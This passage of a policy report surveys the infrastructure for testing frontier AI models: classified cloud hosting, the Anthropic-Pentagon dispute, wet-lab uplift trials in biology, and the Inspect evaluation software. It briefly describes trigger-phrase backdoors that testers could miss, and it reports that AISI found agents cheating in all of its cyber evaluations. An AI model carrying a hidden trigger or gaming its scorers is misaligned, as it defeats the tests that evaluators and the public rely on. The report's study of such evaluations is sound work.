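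Oak Ridge is offering Lux for open science, and tests that use secret nuclear questions could not run on it unless officials approved it for Restricted Data. Those tests need computers like Venado at Los Alamos or its planned companion, Mission, which the laboratory intends for weapons research. Vox reported in April 2026 that Mission would begin operating that summer, but Lockwood gives 2027 as its delivery date.

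## Commercial classified clouds as hosts for frontier models, 2024 to 2026

The Los Alamos machines are used for weapons research, which leaves little time free on them. An agency that wants to ask a model classified questions can instead rent servers in a classified cloud region, as NNSA did with Amazon for its first tests of Claude. Four large companies sell such space to the US government: Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded all four a shared contract worth up to $9 billion.

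### How a classified region is built and run

A classified region has its own buildings and network but offers many of the same services as a public cloud. Amazon's first classified region "essentially replicated" its public cloud on secured premises for the intelligence agencies, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). It came out of a 2013 contract reportedly worth $600 million.

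Amazon Web Services (AWS) says it opened its first Top Secret cloud region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017. It later added a second region at each level, partly so that work could continue if the first failed. The second Top Secret region is more than 1,000 miles from the original in northern Virginia, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021). The second Secret region opened in October 2025. Its data centers and network follow Intelligence Community Directives, the common rules of the US intelligence agencies, according to AWS (2025).

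The people who run a classified region need clearances, because anyone who replaces a disk or reads an error log could see secret data. AWS's *Security on a global scale* describes an Amazon team that builds and installs tools on air-gapped networks.

To bring new software into a classified cloud, staff typically scan each file for malicious code, check that its digital fingerprint matches the original's, and send it through a cross-domain system, which passes approved files between networks at different security levels. AWS offers one called Diode, named after the electronic part that lets current flow in only one direction. The copying itself is quick, taking a little over two hours for a terabyte of weights at one gigabit per second.

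Each region also needs approval from the agencies that use it. The Pentagon rates cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers Secret data. The intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, their rule for accepting the risk of a computer system. Amazon Web Services says its Secret cloud has approval under both.

| Company | Approved for | First frontier model publicly known to have run there |
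|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Top Secret since 2014, Secret since 2017 | Claude, 2024 |
| Microsoft | Secret and Top Secret | GPT-4, May 2024, for testing only |
| Google | Secret and Top Secret since 2024 | Gemini, 2025 |
| Oracle | Secret and Top Secret | Unclear |

Unlike a shared region, Google's air-gapped system can sit in a customer's own building. A weapons laboratory could therefore rent current hardware and keep it inside its own perimeter.

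Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to deploy models on the government's classified networks (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). In May 2024, a Microsoft executive described GPT-4 in the company's Top Secret cloud as the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet (Manson 2024). Both claims could be true, because officials had not yet approved Microsoft's model for real work at the time.

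### How a new model gets in

A developer needs a facility clearance, an official finding that the company may handle classified work, before its staff can support classified projects. The company goes through this process once rather than for each model. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

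The order, from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, also contains the best public account of how a model is then handed over, tested and approved. Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it gives the model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to feedback. If the results are good enough, officials approve the model for operational use.

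In January 2025 Microsoft announced that 26 more products in its Top Secret cloud had been authorized under Directive 503. One was Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models (Microsoft (2025)). A new model can then be added to an approved service, but someone still has to check the model.

Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the cloud provider, which court documents suggest is Amazon, must both test and approve the new model, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026).

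Anthropic told a court that once a model is running, the company can't see the prompts and has no "kill switch" to turn it off, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This suits evaluators, but it also means the developer's engineers can't check the logs to find out why a model is underperforming.

The Pentagon therefore already has people who check each new model before its staff rely on it. They mainly check whether the model works and is safe to install, so they would miss many of the dangers a testbed is meant to find, and could pass a model that gives excellent advice on making a nerve agent.

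### How long it takes

Microsoft spent 18 months preparing its first Top Secret deployment, including an overhaul of an AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*. GPT-4 had been public for almost 14 months when Microsoft announced the deployment on May 7, 2024. Pentagon officials still had to wait for accreditation before they could use the model, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024).

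Approval came eight months later and covered a newer model, GPT-4o, according to DefenseScoop. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, so it also took about eight months to go from public release to approved Top Secret use. By then OpenAI had released o1, which was stronger at difficult reasoning. At Los Alamos, o3 took about four months. These cases suggest that the wait shortens once the buildings and the service have approval, but they are too few to give a reliable average.

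Unclassified services offer much more current models. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies got GPT-5.6 on August 4, 2026, while it was still OpenAI's latest model family. The service they used had approval from FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews cloud products for unclassified use.

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that officials can move faster under pressure. In June 2026 they were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By early September about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude. But all these models were for everyday use, and most had probably been public for some time. If an unreleased model took eight months to reach evaluators and the company planned to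 release it in one month, the evaluators would start seven months after the release.

### How much hardware a test needs

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each is stored at one byte. An accelerator, or AI chip, such as AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory, so evaluators need at least six to hold the weights alone (1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2), and the model also needs working memory to run. Manufacturers usually put eight accelerators in a server, which gives 1,536 gigabytes in total and leaves 536 for everything besides the weights.

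Most of that remaining memory holds the model's record of the text it has processed. The record's size depends on the model's design. For example, a model with 60 layers, each storing eight pairs of vectors per token, with 128 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, needs about 246 kilobytes per token (2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes). An agent with 200,000 tokens of instructions, notes and program output would need about 49 gigabytes, so 10 agents would fit on the server at once.

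A full round of agent tests might look like this:

- There are 200 tasks, and the agent tries each one 10 times because its results vary.
- Evaluators test both the ordinary version and the reduced-safeguard version, for a total of 4,000 runs.
- In each run the agent writes 100,000 tokens at 25 tokens a second, which takes 4,000 seconds.
- It spends another 4,000 seconds waiting for programs to finish and processing their output.
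- The server always runs 10 agents at once, and no run has to be repeated.

The whole round takes 3.2 million seconds (4,000 × 8,000 ÷ 10), or about 37 days on one server. Eight servers, with 64 accelerators in total, would finish in under five days. If every run took ten times as long, those eight servers would need more than six weeks. This estimate leaves out the ordinary computers that the agents would work on or attack.

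At an assumed price of $10 per accelerator-hour, the original round would cost about $71,000. Even at five times that price, it would use less than 4% of the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI in fiscal 2026. But a classified region may not have 64 free accelerators whenever a new model arrives. Reserving them for a year would cost $5.6 million at the lower price, more than half the center's budget. Sharing the servers with another agency would reduce the cost, but the center would need to be able to claim them at short notice.

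### Using a model and evaluating it

Hosting a model for officials to use doesn't make it ready for evaluation. Evaluators need the version about to be released and a version whose safeguards the developer has reduced, while intelligence analysts want an approved, stable one.

Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic made for national security customers, has fewer restrictions than the public Claude models. The Pentagon began using it in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Evaluators who tested Claude Gov would avoid some of these refusals, but its scores might not match the public model's.

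The logs may also lack details that evaluators need. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see. An evaluator needs the complete conversation, the settings, and every command an agent ran, so that someone else can check the evaluation score or find out why a run failed. Evaluators can record all of this if they run the model themselves on rented servers, but if they only buy access to a finished service, they depend on what its interface provides.

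One Pentagon official complained of being unable to build agents or connect other software to the models on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. The official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Evaluators with only a chat window would have to paste in thousands of questions by hand and couldn't run most agent tests.

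Usage rules also differ. A developer's terms normally prohibit requests for help with chemical weapons, which some evaluators need to make. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations but still excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these terms only by contract, since it couldn't see what users typed. A testing agency should still get a written exemption before it starts, and permission to fine-tune the model if its tests require it.

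### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons led to the largest conflict so far between the US government and an AI developer. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept these two. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems.

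The order quickly affected NNSA, which tests models for nuclear knowledge. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It isn't clear whether this stopped any evaluations, but the disagreement over military contracts put NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began in 2024, at risk.

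Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk under two different laws. It won in California on August 27, when the judge found that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism. It lost in Washington, D.C., on September 25, when an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

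The two courts disagreed about the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorized work. The California judge pointed out that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and had not explained why those tests would miss hidden biases. In principle, they could miss them, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and testers who didn't know the phrase would probably not discover the behavior. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than comparable AI models.

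On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

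The rest of the government did not treat Anthropic consistently. Intelligence agencies worked with the company to test whether Mythos could find weaknesses in highly secure government systems, and it found some within hours, according to an official (Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official cautioned that the model could not necessarily exploit a weakness as quickly as it found it. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the civilian testing center. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official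 reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

The Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic, whereas people who worry about renting usually expect the vendor to cut off the customer. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it had no way to shut down the models already running. A testing agency therefore has to consider that its own government, as well as a company, could end its access over a dispute.

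Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, as Vincent reported. By then ChatGPT and Grok had replaced Claude in Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting. Switching models works for a military that can accept any of several capable ones, but evaluators can't learn what Claude can do by testing ChatGPT. The waivers in the June 2026 memorandum could protect some tests, but only if officials choose to grant them.

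### Renting and building

Renting gets a testbed started quickly because the cloud companies already have accredited buildings and cleared operators. They also have a commercial reason to keep buying new chips, whereas a laboratory that buys a supercomputer usually keeps it for years. The example above also needs so little computing that building a data center for evaluation would make little sense unless agencies needed one for other reasons.

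The main objection to using commercial clouds is that the companies running them have a stake in the results. Google develops Gemini and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and makes its own models, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Oracle supplies OpenAI with data centers. If evaluators ran their own software and compared some answers with those from the developer's servers, a cloud company couldn't easily change a score unnoticed. It has more influence over the price, the available hardware and how soon a test can begin.

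A developer might also hesitate to put an unreleased model on a competitor's machines, though this probably matters less than it seems, since Anthropic already runs Claude on Google's public cloud. Still, a testbed with contracts at two or more cloud companies could let each developer choose a host it trusts.

Hegseth's order, which would have barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, showed how closely hosts and developers are tied together. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and sell computing to Anthropic, so a strict reading would have forced them to choose between the two. The California court ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban.

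Companies are adding a lot of secure capacity. In November 2025 Amazon promised to spend up to $50 billion on data centers for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its classified and unclassified government regions. The eight servers in the example would draw about 80 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of one percent of that new capacity. On June 30, 2026, Amazon opened a Secret cloud to industry and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). The credits probably won't help NIST's testing center, because NIST isn't an intelligence agency. The industry cloud might help, because a cleared testing company could use it to run secret questions without building its own server room.

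A month later, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos announced another option. They plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited for compartmented intelligence, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). CoreWeave doesn't compete with the frontier developers, but it isn't fully independent of them, since OpenAI is one of its large customers.

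The government's own plans are less definite. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, and assigned NIST and its testing center to help write the technical standards. The "AI test range" in the 2026 memorandum could host classified evaluations permanently, but only if Congress funds it. Until then, a testing agency that wants current chips at the Secret or Top Secret level will most likely have to rent them or borrow time on another agency's machines.

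## Biodefense laboratories and wet-lab tests of AI assistance, 2024 to 2026

Evaluators can ask a model secret questions about pathogens on a classified server. To find out whether someone with the model's help could do the laboratory work, they need a wet lab, where people handle liquids, cells and other biological material. The US government owns several of the most secure wet labs in the world, but the published tests of AI assistance have needed little of that security. Good tasks, people to run the tests and time have been much harder to find than secure labs.

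### What written questions leave out

A written test such as DualChem measures how well a model answers clear questions that experts wrote. A beginner in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, pick the right bottle from a shelf and keep cells alive for weeks. Some of this takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a model's instruction to continue once the cells look healthy doesn't much help a beginner who has never seen unhealthy ones.

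As long as models scored below experts on written biology tests, companies could use the scores to help rule out risks, because a low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much. By early 2025 this no longer worked. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the nonprofit METR (2026). A high score doesn't show whether a beginner could use what the model knows.

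A physical test measures how well a person and a model perform together. Researchers randomly assign beginners to a group with a model and the internet or a control group with only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete the same task. They need the control group because some beginners succeed with textbooks and videos alone.

### The government's biodefense laboratories

Several of the main laboratories are at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland. One is the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which the Department of Homeland Security owns. Its scientists study how dangerous particular agents would be as weapons and help the FBI trace biological attacks. Another, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, develops vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

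The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has high-containment laboratories in Atlanta, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has them in Montana. The Energy Department's laboratories are stronger in genetics and computing than in handling deadly microbes, though Livermore has a small facility for pathogens that spread through the air.

The specialists at these laboratories may be more useful to an AI testbed than the buildings. Like the nuclear experts at the weapons laboratories, they could write and grade secret questions. They could also judge how closely a harmless laboratory task resembles a dangerous one.

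### Biosafety levels and select agents

CDC and NIH publish a joint manual that describes four biosafety levels:

- Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. An ordinary teaching laboratory is enough.
- Level 2 is for moderate hazards, including many human cell lines. Staff restrict access and do work that could create splashes or droplets inside ventilated cabinets.
- Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis. Air flows into the room and not out of it, and staff enter through two sets of doors.
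- Level 4 is for deadly microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus. Staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

A separate set of rules covers select agents, the roughly 60 microbes and toxins that the federal government lists because they could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Laboratories that hold them must register with CDC or the Agriculture Department, accept inspections and get approval for transfers. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The rules also cover genetic material, such as DNA, that can produce infectious forms of listed viruses.

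A government laboratory can be ordered to stop work. In July 2019 CDC suspended the Army institute's work with select agents, partly because of problems with decontaminating wastewater, and full operations did not resume until the following spring. In April 2025 NIH halted research at its own Fort Detrick facility over safety concerns. A testbed that relied on one of these buildings could lose months to a similar shutdown.

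Having untrained people try to make a listed virus would require an FBI check on each of them and put beginners near lethal material. Anyone who succeeded would also have made the kind of virus the test was meant to help keep people from making. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks that require similar skills. These tasks need only a Level 2 laboratory, which universities, hospitals and companies across the country have.

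High-containment rooms could still help trained scientists check a model's advice about a real pathogen. But the check would show only whether the advice is right, not whether a beginner could follow it.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint laboratory study that would test GPT-4o, a model with vision and voice capabilities, with both experts and novices. The published study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was a smaller pilot with novices only. Its 10 participants were laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five only the internet.

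The participants had about three days to make a common laboratory bacterium produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. An instrument used to check the results confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without it.

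These numbers are too small to establish an effect. If seven of the ten people would have finished regardless of o1, chance alone would put at least four of them in the o1 group half the time. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck, which probably helped both groups and made the task easier than it would be for someone working alone.

The observations were more useful than the scores. In early sessions with the model that could see and speak, volunteers found the video and voice distracting and mostly relied on the text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

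Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that choosing the task was the main technical difficulty. A good task should be safe despite any mistake a beginner is likely to make, and it should resemble something an attacker would need to do. Where possible, instruments should measure the outcome so that the result doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. The task should also have separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next.

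The task should be hard enough that almost nobody in the control group can finish it, because a model can't raise a success rate that is already close to 100%. The insulin task was too easy by this standard. The team suggested making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabeled samples. These changes could work, but each one risks making the task less like the real threat.

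### What the British institute found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely", but 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a 54% chance, which is 2.7 times the original 20%.

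The institute scores written plans on a 10-point scale, where a plan scoring below five lacks an essential component. AI graders score the plans in its tests of what models can write, and scientists have tried selected plans in a wet lab to validate the scores. The 4.7 figure therefore measures how well people could write a plan with AI, but not how many of them could have carried it out.

Transformer also quoted the institute's finding from internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (a large language model). This finding is more relevant, but it shows uplift only if a similar group without a model does worse. The institute wrote that it aimed to release more of its laboratory research later.

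### The Active Site trial

The largest public experiment took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Active Site, a research organization, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a Level 2 laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

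The five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells, and measured genetic material. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

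Seventy-seven people could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. An independent statistician assigned people to the groups using NIST's public source of random numbers, so outsiders could check that nobody had tampered with the assignment. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before delivering them, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each came from.

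The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it, so the result doesn't rule out that AI helped.

The AI group also did better on other measures. About 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step in 21 cases. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how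 few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the summer study, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had expected 12% and 27%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is a judgment about the world outside the laboratory, which the trial couldn't measure.

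### Why the written and laboratory results disagree

Novices gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, while 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models working alone, so they failed to use some of the models' ability even without lab work.

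Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation for the difference, since watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it. The popularity of YouTube supports this explanation. Hong and colleagues also noted that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas beginners may not know what to ask. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment could have helped a model find the problem. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

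The models' mistakes were another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces before doing any work by hand. A model can choose the pieces entirely on a computer.

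The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task. That made handwork look like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the handwork was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

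The 41% is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that beginners would keep failing however good the models became. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better. The effect could therefore be larger with these models, but measuring it would require repeating the trial.

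Improved written tests could narrow the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that many older tests may miss the ambiguity of real work because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers. A model that can interpret a blurry picture of a failed experiment should be more useful to a beginner, but the beginner still has to take the picture and act on the answer.

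### What a trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to METR. That is roughly 27 times the $71,000 estimated above for a round of agent tests on rented servers, but it is not unusually expensive for biology. METR put the cost of one leading written test at $2.9 million. It considered finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, especially people who could keep a trial with more than a hundred participants running smoothly.

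The US government could easily find a room for such a trial, but it would also need a team with experience in both biology and experiments on people, approval from an ethics board, and participants who could attend for weeks. It could contract with an organization that already has such a team. Running the trial inside a weapons laboratory would add building access rules and make recruitment harder, with little benefit if the tasks were harmless and the models public.

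A trial large enough to give a clear answer could cost much more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% without AI to 12% with it, evaluators would need about 350 people in each group by the usual formula ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 353). At Active Site's average cost, 700 people would cost nearly $9 million of the center's $10 million budget for fiscal 2026. The real figure would be lower because many setup costs don't grow with the number of participants. Easier tasks or measures of partial progress would also reduce the number of people needed.

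Experts are harder to study than beginners because they are busy and expensive, and the work they might do with AI is more dangerous. Published studies of experts have mostly used written exercises. In tests with Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in 2026, PhD-level biologists with AI earned 64% of the available points on a planning exercise, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but none of the plans seemed fully workable. An attacker with some training may gain more from AI than a complete novice, but no large public laboratory trial has tested this.

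### Results about models that companies have replaced

The Los Alamos pilot used o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. The pilot's results appeared a year later, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. Participants in the Active Site trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, so the trial provides little evidence about either model. As far as is publicly known, nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

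A company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is less time than participants need to grow cells and repeat failed steps. METR proposed running laboratory trials about twice a year and using quicker tests on each new model in between. The trials would show how far to trust the quicker tests. Once a trial has its laboratory and participants, adding another model is fairly easy.

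This plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial reveals a serious problem six months after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can strengthen its filters, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. For models with public weights, evaluators would need stronger evidence before release or have to accept more uncertainty.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also thought laboratory trials were too slow to run for every model release. They suggested using a few large trials to find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then building tests of those points with text, pictures and sound. For example, an evaluator could show each new model a photograph of an unfamiliar machine and check whether it describes a red button that isn't there.

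A trial can also go faster if it compares a new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A similar trial in biology could cover planning or a single short step in a day, but cells would still take as long to grow. The trial would also measure only the improvement between models, not how much either one helps compared with the internet.

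### The center's draft guidance

NIST's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. A draft on automated benchmarks from early 2026 described them as less effective for evaluations that involve people, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). The uplift guidance was still an initial draft in December 2026, so the center had no final standard for uplift studies. The published trials and two other guides illustrate the choices involved in such studies.

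A control group without AI is becoming difficult to arrange. Active Site had to block chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages, and four of the 76 people in its control group still reported occasionally using AI for help with the study. Removing those four didn't change the conclusions. Few people outside a trial now work without AI, so evaluators may also want a group that uses an older public model. Comparing users of a new model with that group shows what the new model's release would add, while comparing them with people who have only the internet shows how much AI helps in total.

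For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies. The solutions they documented include shared libraries of standard tasks, and testing systems with numbered versions so that researchers can tell exactly what changed between studies. If Los Alamos and Active Site had used the same task, readers could compare their results directly. But a government would probably want to keep some tasks secret, as it does with test questions.

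*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adapts a social science framework for judging experiments by four criteria: whether there is enough data, whether the treatment caused the difference, whether the tasks represent what the researchers meant to measure, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. Active Site's trial was strong on causation because it used random assignment and hid the group assignments from the graders. It was weaker on the amount of data and on how well its results apply to later models.

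Kelly and colleagues added a fifth principle, which covers transparency and whether others can repeat and verify a study. Active Site registered its main measure before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone learned which group had done better. After the sessions ended, but before it learned the results by group, it lowered the threshold for success in producing the virus. It disclosed this change. A government trial that had to keep some details secret could do the same by filing its plan with a reviewer who has a security clearance and could later confirm that nobody had changed the measure to suit the result.

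## Evaluation software, isolated test environments and secret question sets, 2024 to 2026

Laboratory trials take months, so evaluators judge most new models with tests that a computer can run in hours or days. Much of the software for these tests is free because Britain's AISI has published what it built. Finding a safe place for an AI agent to work during a test is harder than getting the software, as several accidents in 2026 showed. So is writing questions that no model has seen before.

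### One run in Inspect

AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, to the public in May 2024. It now develops the program with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, founded. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can break into computers and has 100 practice tasks. In each task the model must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on another machine. Following the official guide, AISI's *Inspect*, the run would go roughly like this:

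1. Inspect loads the tasks. Each one has an instruction for the model and a target, which here is the flag.
2. The evaluator chooses a model. Inspect can connect to more than 20 providers, or to a model on the evaluator's own machines through programs such as vLLM, which the Sandia engineers used. The tasks stay the same when the model changes.
3. The model gets tools, such as a command line and a way to run Python code. It chooses a command, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on messages, tokens, time or cost.
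4. Inspect records the messages, commands and outputs in a log.
5. A scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag. For free-text answers, a second model can compare the response with the target.
6. The evaluator repeats the tasks, and Inspect calculates the success rate and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result.

Minor evaluation settings can change a model's score. For example, unless the evaluator names another grader, the model under test grades its own written answers. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured ability and even how fast models seem to be improving. Two agencies could therefore report different scores for the same model only because one let the agent use more computing.

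AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A scorer that looks only for the flag counts a cheat as a success, so someone has to check the logs. AISI has released two programs, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help people analyze thousands of pages of logs.

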